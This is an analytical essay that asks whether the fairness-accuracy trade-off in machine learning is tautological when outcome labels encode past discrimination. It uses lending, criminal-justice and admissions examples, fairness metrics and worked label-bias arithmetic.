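# Whether the fairness-accuracy trade-off is tautological when accuracy labels encode past discrimination

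## Accuracy, fairness and the trade-off between them

The fairness-accuracy trade-off is the loss of predictive accuracy that often follows when designers require a machine-learning model to treat social groups more equally. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) lists reports of it from criminal justice, child welfare, hiring and advertising. People usually discuss the trade-off in terms of how much accuracy to give up for a given gain in fairness. But a model's accuracy is its agreement with records of past outcomes. Where discrimination shaped those records, a fairer model may score worse partly because it does not reproduce the discrimination, and it is then unclear what the loss of accuracy represents.

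The American lending platform Upstart was involved in a public dispute about this trade-off. Its model uses data that include applicants' education to predict whether they will default on a consumer loan or repay it early. In December 2020 Upstart agreed with two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, that the law firm Relman Colfax would test the model for discrimination. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) reported that the approval rate for Black applicants was less than 90 per cent of the rate for white applicants. The firm also found an alternative version of the model that would have narrowed the gap and, in its view, would probably have met Upstart's business needs.

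Relman Colfax and Upstart never agreed on how much performance a fairer model may give up. Relman Colfax proposed accepting any alternative whose measured performance fell within the range of uncertainty around the existing model's score. Upstart declined to adopt this standard, replying that it would unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models. In the last report of the series, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), Relman Colfax remarked that fairer alternatives often score worse because the developers optimised the existing model on the same metric used for the comparison.

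Relman Colfax also mentioned in a footnote that the training data covered only loans that Upstart had approved and the applicant had accepted. If an earlier version of the model had rejected someone who would have repaid, there was no repayment record to reveal the mistake, so the mistake did not lower the measured accuracy of either the existing model or the fairer one. The accuracy that Upstart wanted to protect was therefore measured only on a population that its own past decisions had selected.

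### What accuracy measures

A classifier is a rule that takes facts about a person and returns one of a fixed set of answers: lend or refuse, hire or reject. Developers do not write the rule by hand. They fit it to a training set, a file of past cases in which the right answer, or what passes for it, already stands beside each person's details. That answer is the label. To check that the rule works on people outside the training set, they hold back some of the labelled cases as a test set and count how often the classifier's predictions match the labels there. Smith and colleagues, who study property-tax assessment, fitted their models to earlier house sales in each county and tested them on the most recent year of sales. (Their models predict a price, not a yes or no, but the procedure is the same.)

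Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, call accuracy in this sense "label alignment". It is the probability P(Ŷ = Y) that the prediction Ŷ matches the recorded label Y.

A held-out test can show that a model has merely memorised its training cases, but it can't reveal a mistake that runs through all the data, because the test labels come from the same source as the training labels. Cooper and Abrams give the harmless example of an annotator who mistakes Pomeranians for cats. A classifier that learns this mistake will label new Pomeranians as cats, and if the same annotator labelled the test set, those answers will be scored as correct.

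So it matters what a label records. Suppose a bank's loan officers marked every past applicant as a good or bad risk, and marked three applicants from a disadvantaged group as bad. Ana had ample income and would have repaid, but the officer marked her down because of her neighbourhood. Ben would have missed his payments, but only because his employer paid members of his group less than others for the same work. Carl would have defaulted even if he had been paid any fair wage.

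| Applicant | Recorded label (Y) | Intended label (Y*) | Counterfactual label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | bad risk | good risk | good risk |
| Ben | bad risk | bad risk | good risk |
| Carl | bad risk | bad risk | bad risk |

The recorded label is the outcome in the data that developers use to train and score the classifier. The intended label is what the bank wanted the recorded label to capture, here whether the applicant would repay. The counterfactual label is the outcome the person would have had without the injustice at issue, here unequal pay. A classifier that refuses all three applicants has a recorded accuracy of three out of three and an intended accuracy (its agreement with the intended labels) of two out of three. It matches only one of the three counterfactual labels.

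Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) make similar distinctions in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, using different terms. They use "statistical bias" for a systematic mismatch between the data and the world as it currently is. The bank's file has this bias if officers regularly marked people down as they did Ana. Ben's mark is accurate, but something went wrong in the world that the file describes, which they call societal bias. They point out that even a perfect measurement of crime would contain societal bias, because crime rates reflect social structures, including how a society defines crime.

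*Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) assigns a case like Ben's to the decision-maker. The prediction should capture his true risk, and the rule that turns predictions into decisions should then make up for the injustice. *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020) leaves more room for changing the model itself, since the designers of a decision-support system may want it to mimic "the world as it should be". Under either approach, the counterfactual label is hard to determine because it depends on which injustice one removes, and the bank's files contain only the first of the table's three columns.

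### Three measures of fairness

Measuring a trade-off between fairness and accuracy requires a numerical measure of fairness too. The most common measures in this literature compare how a classifier treats two groups. Here, A denotes group membership, with values 0 and 1, and Ŷ = 1 denotes the favourable prediction, such as loan approval.

Demographic parity holds when each group receives positive predictions at the same rate:

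P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, had two complaints about it. A bank could satisfy it by lending to qualified people in one group and to unqualified people in the other, so long as the percentages matched. And if the groups really do repay at different rates, it rules out even a classifier that predicts every repayment correctly. They proposed two measures that look at the label as well. Equal opportunity holds when, among people labelled positive, each group receives positive predictions at the same rate:

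P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1)

Equalised odds asks for this and also for equal rates of positive prediction among people labelled negative:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 1)

Unlike the other two measures, demographic parity does not use Y. The head-counts that *FACT* (Kim, Chen and Talwalkar, 2020) uses to compare fairness measures show the difference. Demographic parity compares each group's true positives plus false positives, divided by the size of the group. The label determines whether an approval counts as a true or a false positive, but does not change the sum. Equal opportunity compares each group's true positives divided by the number of people in the group labelled positive, and changing the labels can change both numbers. Ana, whom the officers marked a bad risk, does not enter this calculation, so the bank could refuse her and everyone like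 her without violating equal opportunity.

*Bias in Machine Learning* raises the general problem that most statistical measures of bias treat the recorded label as correct, even where it is a biased human decision, such as a past loan approval. Hardt and colleagues acknowledged this problem in their own proposal, warning that the measurement of the target might be "unreliable or biased".

### Where the trade-off comes from

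Suppose 200 people apply for loans, 100 from each of two groups, and the bank's files label 60 people in one group and 40 in the other as good risks. The groups' base rates are then 60 and 40 per cent. A classifier that reproduces every label has a recorded accuracy of 100 per cent. It also meets equal opportunity and equalised odds, since in both groups it approves everyone with a good label and nobody with a bad one. But it misses demographic parity by 20 percentage points. To close the gap, the bank has to approve people with bad labels in the group with the lower base rate, refuse people with good labels in the other group, or do both. Any of these requires changing at least 20 predictions, and changing 20 lowers recorded accuracy to 90 per cent. If the bank only narrows the gap to 10 points, recorded accuracy can stay at 95 per cent.

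These combinations lie on a trade-off frontier, the set of classifiers for which improving either accuracy or fairness means lowering the other. Its shape depends on the fairness measure. If we use equal opportunity instead of demographic parity, the frontier in this example shrinks to a single point, because the most accurate classifier is already perfectly fair by that measure.

Real classifiers make mistakes, but the reason for the trade-off carries over, and it is elementary. Researchers commonly treat fair learning as a constrained optimisation: among the available classifiers that satisfy a fairness condition, find the most accurate. The classifiers that satisfy the condition are a subset of all the available ones, and the best member of a subset cannot beat the best member of the whole set. With F for the available classifiers and C for those that satisfy the condition,

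max accuracy over F ∩ C ≤ max accuracy over F

The two sides are equal only if one of the most accurate classifiers satisfies the condition. Kim and colleagues also use a softer version, in which the developer minimises the squared error rate plus λ times the squared violation of fairness. Setting λ to zero ignores fairness, and raising it increases fairness but reduces accuracy.

*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) proves how much accuracy is lost by departing from the Bayes optimal classifier, the one with the lowest possible error given the available features. If both kinds of mistake count equally, this classifier predicts positive whenever η, the probability that a person with given features has a positive label, is at least one half. Any other classifier adds |2η − 1| to the expected number of errors for each person on whom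 it disagrees. Refusing someone with a 70 per cent chance of a positive label raises the chance of a mistake from 30 to 70 per cent, a rise of 40 points. For someone at 51 per cent, the rise is only 2 points. A lender therefore loses little accuracy if it can achieve fairness by changing borderline decisions, but much more if it has to overturn confident ones.

Hardt and colleagues measured this for lending, using profit in place of accuracy. They took 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, counted a person as a defaulter after a payment at least 90 days late on any account in the following 18 to 24 months, and assumed a lender who makes a profit when more than 82 per cent of borrowers do not default. A single cut-off for all races kept 99.3 per cent of the maximum profit. Equal opportunity kept 92.8 per cent, equalised odds 80.2 per cent and demographic parity 69.8 per cent. Equalised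 odds could not have kept more profit than equal opportunity, because it imposes the same condition plus another. Demographic parity came last because of how scores and defaults differed between the racial groups in these data, and it need not come last in other data.

A particular lender or agency does not necessarily have to give up accuracy to become fairer. The inequality compares the best classifiers available, and a model in use can be well inside the frontier, with room to improve both accuracy and fairness. Smith and colleagues found this in American property-tax assessment. Assessors work from sparse data and tend to overvalue cheap houses and undervalue expensive ones, so owners of cheap houses pay too much tax. In simulations using 26 million sales, adding more property features usually made the assessments more accurate, and when accuracy improved, fairness almost always improved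 too. Smith and colleagues leave open whether better models would eventually reach a frontier where further gains in accuracy reduce fairness.

The inequality means that a fairness condition cannot raise the highest attainable recorded accuracy, but the condition could still raise or lower intended accuracy, which the developer was not maximising. Theoretical work often sets aside the difference between the two. Liang, Lu and Mu (2022) define the frontier in *Algorithm Design* for the case where fairness means equal error rates across groups, and they assume that the training and test data come from the same population. They leave to future work the case in which the training data reflect historical biases that no longer describe the present. In the example of the 200 applicants, the arithmetic is the same whether the base rates of 60 and 40 per cent reflect the applicants themselves or how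 the officers marked them.

Cooper and Abrams argue that research on the trade-off routinely ignores this dependence on the label. They conclude that if accuracy measurements encode past unfairness, the trade-off is between fairness and unfairness and is "tautological".

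## How past discrimination gets into outcome labels

Cooper and Abrams's conclusion depends on accuracy measurements encoding past unfairness. Whether they do depends on where the labels came from. Discrimination can make a label wrong about the person it describes. It can also leave every label correct but keep some people out of the data, or affect people years before anyone records anything about them.

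### Past decisions used as labels

Sometimes the label records a person's past decision, such as whether a firm hired an applicant or a loan officer rated someone a bad risk. The organisation wants to know who is suitable but has no direct record of that, so it uses these past decisions instead. The labels are wrong wherever group membership swayed the decision-makers' judgement of who was suitable.

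*A Blot on the Profession*, a 1988 editorial reproduced by the AI Incident Database, describes how St George's Hospital Medical School in London automated such verdicts. Dr Franglen, a member of staff, studied how the admissions staff chose applicants for interview and wrote a program to do the same. Franglen adjusted it until, by 1979, its results had a 90–95 per cent correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Women and applicants from racial minorities had a lower chance of an interview, whatever their academic record.

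Two senior lecturers reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality in 1986, and the commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or origin. According to the editorial, the program was "merely reflecting" existing bias.

Franglen judged the program by its agreement with the panel. To the extent that the panel had marked people down for their names, a version that ignored names would have matched the panel less well and so looked worse. Sixty in 2,000 is only 3 per cent, so discrimination can deny many people an interview while barely changing an overall score.

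### Proxies measured with unequal error

Outcome labels often record a stand-in because nobody can observe the fact of interest. American courts use risk assessment tools to judge whether a defendant will commit another crime, but the data used to build these tools record arrests. Someone who reoffends without being arrested gets the same label as someone who never reoffends.

Arrest records distort outcome labels when the police miss a larger share of offenders in one group than in another. If they missed the same share in every group, the labels would be incomplete but would not favour any group. Suppose 30 per cent of the people in each of two groups reoffend, and the police arrest 60 per cent of the reoffenders in one group and 40 per cent in the other. The recorded rates are then 18 and 12 per cent, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. A model can learn this difference from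 anything that correlates with group, such as neighbourhood, and testing will not reveal the error because the test labels contain the same difference.

*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) cites ample evidence that racial minorities in the United States face a higher risk of arrest, especially for drug and traffic offences, which police actively seek out. Some researchers have therefore preferred arrests for violent crime, where officers have less discretion, as a nearly unbiased measure of offending. Fogliato and colleagues tested this assumption on almost 3.5 million violent incidents, each with one victim and one offender, that police in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016.

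Fogliato and colleagues found similar arrest rates for Black and white offenders in cases of murder and rape once they controlled for the state. For assault and robbery, arrest rates were generally higher for white offenders, largely because jurisdictions where Black people made up more of the offenders had lower arrest rates. The researchers suggest two possible reasons. Police may put fewer resources into the less serious violent crimes when the victims are Black, and Black communities with a history of over-policing may cooperate less with the police. The data cover only crimes that the police knew about, so they can't show what happens with unreported ones.

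If the first explanation is right, discrimination against Black victims makes the records of Black offenders look cleaner than they should. So it is not safe to assume that biased labels always understate how well the disadvantaged group deserves to be treated. An arrest file can err in one direction for drugs and in the other for assault. (Health-care spending, used as a stand-in for medical need, is another proxy with unequal error, and a later section takes it up.)

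Biased decisions and uneven proxies both produce label bias, and Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested how much harm it does. They took seven datasets, including records of income, credit risk and recidivism, and turned a fraction f of the disadvantaged group's favourable training labels into unfavourable ones:

f = P(Y = 0 | Y* = 1, A = disadvantaged group)

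They also removed some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data, to see whether missing people did more damage than wrong labels. They scored the models on unaltered test data. Removing people led to less discrimination than the literature usually claims. Wrong labels were more harmful, particularly when other features revealed group membership. But they treated the original labels as true, and the original labels in a recidivism dataset may already have the weakness that Fogliato and colleagues describe.

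### Outcomes seen only for the people selected

A university learns what grades a student gets only if it admits the student. Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Throw It Away!*, use this example to explain the selective labels problem, in which the data contain outcomes only for people who received a particular decision, usually the favourable one. Lenders such as Upstart want to know which applicants would repay, but their repayment records, which may all be correct, cover only borrowers.

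A lender can only find out what the missing records would have contained by approving some people it would normally refuse. Monedo, which made small loans in Spain, did this, and *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) analyses the results. Of 59,593 applications, Monedo accepted 39,579 in the ordinary way, rejected 18,047 and approved the other 1,967 at random. Among the ordinary borrowers, 39 per cent fell behind on payments for at least three months in a row, compared with 66 per cent of those approved at random.

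A model tested only on past borrowers can therefore look much better than it is. Kozodoi and colleagues measured the difference in simulated data, where they knew whether each applicant would have repaid. When they tested a model on past borrowers, about 1.4 per cent of the loans it approved appeared to be bad, but the figure was about 21 per cent on a representative sample of applicants.

Whether a lender can correct for this depends on why it refused people. If past decisions used only information that is still in the file, then accepted and refused applicants with the same details should repay at the same rate. In symbols, with S = 1 for people the lender selected and X for their recorded details:

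P(S = 1 | X, Y*) = P(S = 1 | X)

The lender can then learn something about the people it refused from any similar people it accepted. The condition fails if staff acted on something the file leaves out. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of employees who overrule the model and reject applicants with a court judgment against them. An officer's personal dislike of an applicant would have the same effect and is even less likely to be in the file.

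Kozodoi and colleagues did not break their results down by race or sex. Selection of this kind becomes selection bias, in the sense used here, when it links group to outcome, and it can make the group that was treated worse look like the better borrowers. For example, there might be two groups in which half the members have a 5 per cent chance of default and half have a 15 per cent chance. If a prejudiced bank approves everyone in the first group but only the safer half of the second, its records will show a default rate of 10 per cent for the first group and 5 per cent for the second, because it rejected the second group's riskier members.

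A bank that applies one rule to everyone can still see different default rates across groups. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, describe a lender that estimates risk perfectly and approves everyone whose risk of default is below 10 per cent. If a larger share of one group's approved borrowers are just under the cut-off, that group's borrowers will default more often. A gap in default rates among borrowers is therefore poor evidence about whether the lender chose them fairly.

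For this reason Coots and colleagues compared profits. They reasoned that a lender who prices risk correctly should earn about the same from each group. They examined 79,251 loans that an American online platform funded in 2019. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7 per cent a year, against 8.3 to 8.8 per cent for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men earned 8.3 per cent and loans to women 9.1 per cent. The platform withheld its own risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained a model on the same variables, without race or gender. They concluded that the platform underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated that of women. Black borrowers who got a loan therefore received relatively favourable terms.

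That finding covers only people who got a loan, so it does not show that the platform treated rejected Black applicants well. It also relies on race and gender estimated from names and locations. Still, it is a reason not to infer the direction of a model's error from the history of the credit market.

### Models that make the next model's data

Once an organisation uses a classifier, the classifier's output can end up as labels in the data for its replacement. The developers intend these labels to describe people, but the labels record the old model's predictions. If the old model learned to mark down applicants from a particular group, the new one will learn to do the same, and a test that uses such labels will count the result as correct.

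Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, simulated long chains of this kind. They trained a first classifier on labels from a reference model and each later classifier on labels from the one before it. They ran similar chains with models that generate images. Accuracy, fairness and the representation of minority groups could all deteriorate within a few generations, even when the original data were unbiased. When they combined the two kinds of chain in an experiment on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, accuracy dropped by 15 per cent and the minority group disappeared from the data.

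A Massachusetts lending case suggests how this might happen in a business. In July 2025 the state's Attorney General announced a settlement with the student lender Earnest (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*). The settlement, an *Assurance of Discontinuance*, sets out the allegations. Earnest scored applicants for refinancing with a model whose variables and weights its staff chose by hand. Until September 2017 one variable was the average default rate at the applicant's college, which the Attorney General said penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Until 2018 underwriters could also override the model, with no written policy on when to do so. In 2019 Earnest introduced a new type of student loan. The Attorney General alleged that Earnest designed the model for this loan, at least in part, to replicate the earlier decisions.

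Earnest denies the allegations and admitted nothing in the settlement. If the allegations are correct, the new model inherited both the old model's scoring and the underwriters' discretion, and its developers could not have separated the two by looking at the decisions alone.

Ordinary credit scoring has a weaker form of feedback, which Kozodoi and colleagues call the acceptance loop. Lenders use the current model to decide who gets a loan, then train the next model on those borrowers' repayments. The current model affects who gets a label but not what the label is, since the borrowers really do repay or default. People it wrongly rejects have no repayment records that lenders could use to train later models.

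A prediction can also change the outcome it is supposed to predict. Wyllie and colleagues point to the maps that the American Home Owners' Loan Corporation drew up in the 1930s, which gave lower ratings to neighbourhoods where Black and Jewish people lived. Government and banks probably used the maps to decide where to lend. This contributed to segregation, kept Black home ownership low and widened the income gap between Black and white families. Income data later collected in those neighbourhoods could have been accurate and still reflected the effects of the maps.

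### Correct records of unequal lives

Ben, in the earlier table of applicants, really would have missed his payments, because his employer underpaid members of his group. Even the most careful data collection would not reveal his counterfactual label.

In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) linked credit bureau records to census data for more than 25 million Americans. They found large gaps in credit scores by race, class and hometown that appear by age 25 and last throughout life. These gaps mainly reflect real differences in how often young adults fell behind on their payments.

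Income and wealth account for at most 10 to 35 per cent of the gaps in missed payments between groups, so unequal pay explains less of these gaps than Ben's case might suggest. By studying people who moved, Bakker and colleagues estimate that where someone grew up accounts for around half of the differences between hometowns. Growing up among people who are likely to repay improves a person's credit record even if it does not raise their adult income.

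People don't choose where they grow up, so part of these differences is arguably undeserved. But the estimate of one half applies to the gaps between places and doesn't measure how much of the racial gap results from discrimination. Counterfactual labels would be hard to work out from these data, because correcting for income alone would leave most of the gap in place, and one would have to decide which features of a childhood count as an injustice. A later section covers the ethical question of whether a lender should use such labels at all.

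### The refused applicant in Cooper and Abrams's example

Cooper and Abrams illustrate label bias with redlining, through which American lenders denied loans to qualified Black applicants. They write that lenders "intentionally marked" these applicants as likely defaulters, and that a model trained on the data would therefore mistake Black non-defaulters for defaulters. But an applicant who was refused a loan had no loan to default on. The example conflates two labels: the loan officer's decision, which exists for every applicant, and repayment, which exists only for borrowers.

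It matters which label the bank uses, because a fairer model would approve qualified people whom the bank once refused.

| What the file records | Label of a qualified applicant whom the bank refused | What happens to recorded accuracy if a new model approves them |
|---|---|---|
| The officer's decision | refused | falls |
| Repayment, for borrowers only | none | no change |
| Repayment, with every refusal counted as a default | defaulter | falls |

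Kozodoi and colleagues list the practice in the last row, labelling all rejected applicants as bad risks, among the simple techniques popular in credit scoring. A bank that does this marks qualified people as defaulters, as Cooper and Abrams describe. Their example also works if the label is the officer's decision, although the model then learns to predict refusals rather than defaults.

Cooper and Abrams' example does not work as it stands for a bank that scores its models only on actual borrowers, as Upstart did. Discrimination still distorts that bank's data, but approving people the bank turned away doesn't lower a model's measured accuracy. Cooper and Abrams say in a footnote that they simplified the example, but they mention the use of postcodes as a stand-in for race, not this problem.

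### Taking the data at face value, or assuming equal groups

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) gives the field's standard description of the gap between what an organisation wants to know and what its files contain. It distinguishes a "construct space" of the qualities on which someone would like to base a decision from an "observed space" of the features that someone can measure. A college may care about intelligence and grit, but it sees test scores and questionnaire answers. The paper defines structural bias as measurement that distorts the differences between groups more than the differences among people within a group. As an example, it cites research showing that verbal questions in the SAT, an American college entrance test, work differently for African-American candidates.

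Friedler and colleagues drew this distinction for features, but it also works for labels. *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) uses it to separate the grade a student received from the grade the student should have received without discrimination. In the terms used here, the recorded label belongs to the observed space and the intended label belongs to the construct space.

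Since nobody can look into the construct space, people have to assume something about it. One assumption, which Friedler and colleagues call "what you see is what you get", is that the data match the underlying qualities apart from a small error. Applied to labels, it means that a recorded difference between groups reflects a real one. The rival assumption is "we're all equal": underneath, the groups have practically the same distribution of the relevant qualities. For labels this is the equal-groups assumption,

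P(Y* = 1 | A = 0) = P(Y* = 1 | A = 1)

The two assumptions conflict whenever the recorded base rates differ. In the previous section's example, the bank's files label 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other as good risks. Taken at face value, these labels mean the groups really differ by 20 points. If we assume the groups are equal, the whole difference comes from bad labels or skewed selection, but the shared true rate could still be 40 per cent, 60 per cent or something else. Both assumptions could also be false. The true rates might be 55 and 45 per cent, with biased officers responsible for the rest of the gap. Friedler and colleagues allow for this, noting that structural bias can come on top of real differences.

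The choice affects which rules count as fair. Friedler and colleagues prove that if the data accurately reflect people's qualities, a rule that treats people with similar data similarly will also treat people with similar qualities similarly. If the measurements are biased, that rule passes the bias on to its decisions. A rule that gives groups equal outcomes, as demographic parity does, avoids discrimination even when the measurements are biased, provided the groups are equal in the qualities being measured. If the groups really differ, it gives the better-qualified group worse decisions than its members' abilities warrant.

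Researchers sometimes adopt the equal-groups assumption without much argument. Rateike and colleagues call it "self-evident" that students from different social groups have a similar distribution of potential, though they acknowledge that some labels may not be independent of group. The assumption is easier to defend for something like innate potential than for repayment over the next three years, which depends on a person's present circumstances.

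Under Friedler and colleagues' second reading of the assumption, the groups may well differ at the time of the decision, but the decision-maker should still treat them as equal because the difference comes from things outside people's control, such as the quality of the neighbourhood school. The mathematics is the same for both readings, but repayment data can test only the factual one, because the second is a view about what people should be held responsible for. A lender could run the test by approving people at random, as Monedo did, and comparing how the groups repay. If they repay at different rates, the groups are not equal in the respect the lender cares about. The factual reading might be enough for Ana, whose officer got the facts wrong. Ben really would have missed his payments, so an argument for approving him has to use the second reading.

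## What a change in measured accuracy means when labels are biased

If an officer wrongly marked Ana as a bad risk, a model that approves her loses recorded accuracy but gains intended accuracy. Cooper and Abrams have such cases in mind when they write that misclassification is sometimes "the correct thing to do". They also ask what it means to "increase" or "decrease" accuracy when past unfairness has affected the labels. When the label is binary, we can answer this by counting.

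### The two parts of recorded accuracy

Let q be the share of people whose recorded label is wrong, meaning that Y differs from Y*. Let C be the share of people whose label is right and whose prediction matches it, and F the share whose label is wrong and whose prediction still matches it. Everyone in the test data then falls into one of four cells:

| | Prediction matches the record | Prediction differs from the record |
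|---|---|---|
| Recorded label is right | C | 1 − q − C |
| Recorded label is wrong | F | q − F |

Recorded accuracy is the sum of the left column. Intended accuracy includes C but not F. It also includes the bottom right cell, because with only two possible labels a prediction that differs from a wrong label must be right. So

recorded accuracy = C + F

intended accuracy = C + q − F

Recorded accuracy minus true accuracy is 2F − q, so recorded accuracy is too high for a classifier that repeats more than half of the wrong labels and too low for one that repeats fewer than half.

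If we compare two classifiers on the same people, q stays the same. Writing Δ for the change from one classifier to the other,

Δ recorded accuracy = ΔC + ΔF

Δ intended accuracy = ΔC − ΔF

A change in C moves the two accuracies together, and a change in F moves them in opposite directions. (With more than two labels, such as five credit grades, a prediction can differ from a wrong label and still be wrong, so a fall in F may raise intended accuracy by less.)

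A study of spinal scans shows how much a model's score can rise when it shares the mistakes in its test labels. In *False Confidence*, Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026) tested a model that outlines vertebrae and discs on neck MRI scans. They compared its outlines for 76 scans with experts' outlines, and then with a second model's. Both models had learned partly from the same expert labels and made similar mistakes. On an overlap score from 0 to 1, the same predictions scored 0.897 against the experts and 0.973 against the second model. The overlap score isn't the same as accuracy, but the gain has the same source as F.

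### Three classifiers

Suppose 200 people apply for loans, 100 from group A and 100 from group B, and 50 in each group are qualified. The bank's records are right except that they list 20 of group B's qualified members as unqualified. So q is 20 out of 200, or 10 per cent.

The first classifier copies the records, approving 50 people in group A and 30 in group B. The second approves exactly the 100 people who are qualified. The third is meant to achieve demographic parity but corrects none of the mistakes. It approves the same people as the first, plus 20 members of group B who really are unqualified.

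| Classifier | Approved in A and B | C | F | Recorded accuracy | Intended accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the records | 50 and 30 | 90% | 10% | 100% | 90% |
| Approves exactly the qualified | 50 and 50 | 90% | 0% | 90% | 100% |
| Adds 20 unqualified people from B | 50 and 50 | 80% | 10% | 90% | 80% |

The second and third classifiers have the same recorded accuracy, and both satisfy demographic parity. The bank can't distinguish them by any measure that uses only predictions, recorded labels and group membership. Each approves 30 members of group B with good labels and 20 with bad ones, and refuses the other 50, all of whom have bad labels. But one gives loans to the 20 people whom the officers wronged, and the other gives loans to 20 people who will not repay.

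Most fairness methods would fall between these two. If k of the 20 extra people are really qualified, intended accuracy is 80 + k per cent, which equals the copying classifier's when k is 10. If the bank picked the 20 at random from the 70 members of group B with bad labels, it would find about six qualified people on average, and intended accuracy would be about 86 per cent. The bank would have achieved parity, but its decisions would be less accurate by either standard.

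### Working back from recorded accuracy

The bank sees only the recorded accuracy, 90 per cent, but wants to know the intended accuracy. Su (2024), in *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification*, compares this to grading a multiple-choice quiz with answer keys from teaching assistants with poor handwriting.

Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, studied the case where the tester knows how often the labels are wrong and the classifier and the labeller are statistically independent. If the classifier is as likely to be wrong about a mislabelled person as about anyone else, F equals q × (1 − intended accuracy), and

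recorded accuracy = q + (1 − 2q) × intended accuracy

With q at 10 per cent, a recorded accuracy of 90 per cent then implies an intended accuracy of 100 per cent. That is right for the second classifier and 20 points too high for the third. For the classifier that copies the records, the formula gives an impossible 112.5 per cent, because that classifier makes exactly the mistakes that the officers made. Developers should expect some overlap in mistakes whenever they train a model on labels from the same source as the test labels.

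Lam and Stork also derived upper and lower bounds on the true error rate for cases where the classifier and the labeller are not independent. The table of four cells also shows that intended accuracy can't differ from recorded accuracy by more than q, since F lies between 0 and q. In the example, intended accuracy must lie between 80 and 100 per cent, and the second and third classifiers are at the two ends of that range. The bounds tighten when recorded accuracy is above 1 − q, because C can't exceed 1 − q and the classifier must therefore be repeating some of the wrong labels. All this requires a value for q, and a later section covers ways to estimate it.

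### When "less accurate" means "less discriminatory"

Suppose that discrimination caused all the wrong labels, and that a classifier counts as less discriminatory if it repeats fewer of them. F then measures the discrimination that a classifier passes on. If two classifiers have the same C, the one with lower recorded accuracy is less discriminatory, and the difference in recorded accuracy equals the difference in F. The first two classifiers in the example have the same C, so the 10-point difference in their recorded accuracy comes entirely from how many of the officers' mistakes each one repeats.

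If C differs as well, recorded accuracy alone does not reveal which part has changed. Recorded accuracy falls while intended accuracy rises exactly when F falls by more than C changes in either direction:

ΔF < −|ΔC|

Suppose instead that F falls by 2 points and C by 5. The new classifier repeats fewer of the officers' mistakes but makes more of its own. It is less discriminatory in the sense above, but its recorded accuracy falls by 7 points and its intended accuracy falls by 3.

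The condition is simpler for a fairness rule that only overturns predictions that matched the recorded labels. Each overturned prediction lowers F if that person's label was wrong and lowers C if it was right, so intended accuracy rises only if more than half of the people affected had wrong labels.

*ABCFair* (2024) reports an experiment on a dataset of school performance that has both biased and less biased labels. Fairness methods lowered accuracy on the biased labels and raised it on the less biased ones.

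But the loss can also fall entirely on C, as in an example from *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020). The example has 400 people in group A, all correctly labelled, and 600 in group B, a quarter of whom are wrongly labelled, with errors in both directions. The classifier sees two yes-or-no features and must apply the same rule to everyone. The most accurate rule on these records has a recorded accuracy of 80 per cent and an intended accuracy of 90 per cent. If the developer requires equal opportunity, measured on the recorded labels, the best remaining rule scores 60 and 70 per cent respectively.

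Both accuracies fall by 20 points because C drops from 77.5 to 57.5 per cent while F stays at 2.5 per cent. Group B gains nothing, because the classifier approves two thirds of its qualified members under either rule. The classifier used to approve all of group A's qualified members and now approves half. Wang and colleagues point out that the new classifier appears to satisfy equal opportunity but does not. So even when the labels are biased, a drop in recorded accuracy may not come from correcting them.

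The condition has two limits. First, real files also contain labels that are wrong for reasons unrelated to discrimination, such as typing errors, and a classifier that stops repeating those errors becomes more accurate without becoming less discriminatory. Second, C, F and q count only people in the test data. If a bank tests its model on past borrowers, the four cells leave out the qualified applicants it refused.

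### Random errors

The size of F depends partly on whether a classifier can predict which labels are wrong. If clerks mistype 10 per cent of labels at random, nothing about an applicant reveals whether their label is wrong. A model may memorise the typing errors in its training data, but it cannot predict those in the test data.

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved under three assumptions that a classifier that gets everyone right also has the highest possible recorded accuracy, 1 − q, where q is the share of wrong labels. They assume that the features make such a classifier possible in principle, that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the person's true class, and that right labels outnumber wrong ones in each class. Under these conditions, it is safe to choose the model with the best recorded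 accuracy, even though that score understates its true accuracy.

They illustrate it with eight equally common kinds of case, where each recorded label has a one in four chance of being wrong. With eight training cases, one of each kind, a model can match every recorded label, including the wrong ones, and is right about only 75 per cent of new cases. With 32 training cases, the right labels outnumber the wrong ones for each kind. The model matches only 75 per cent of its training labels, but it is right about every new case.

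Discriminatory errors don't average out. If officers mark down the same kind of applicant every time, more data only makes the pattern clearer.

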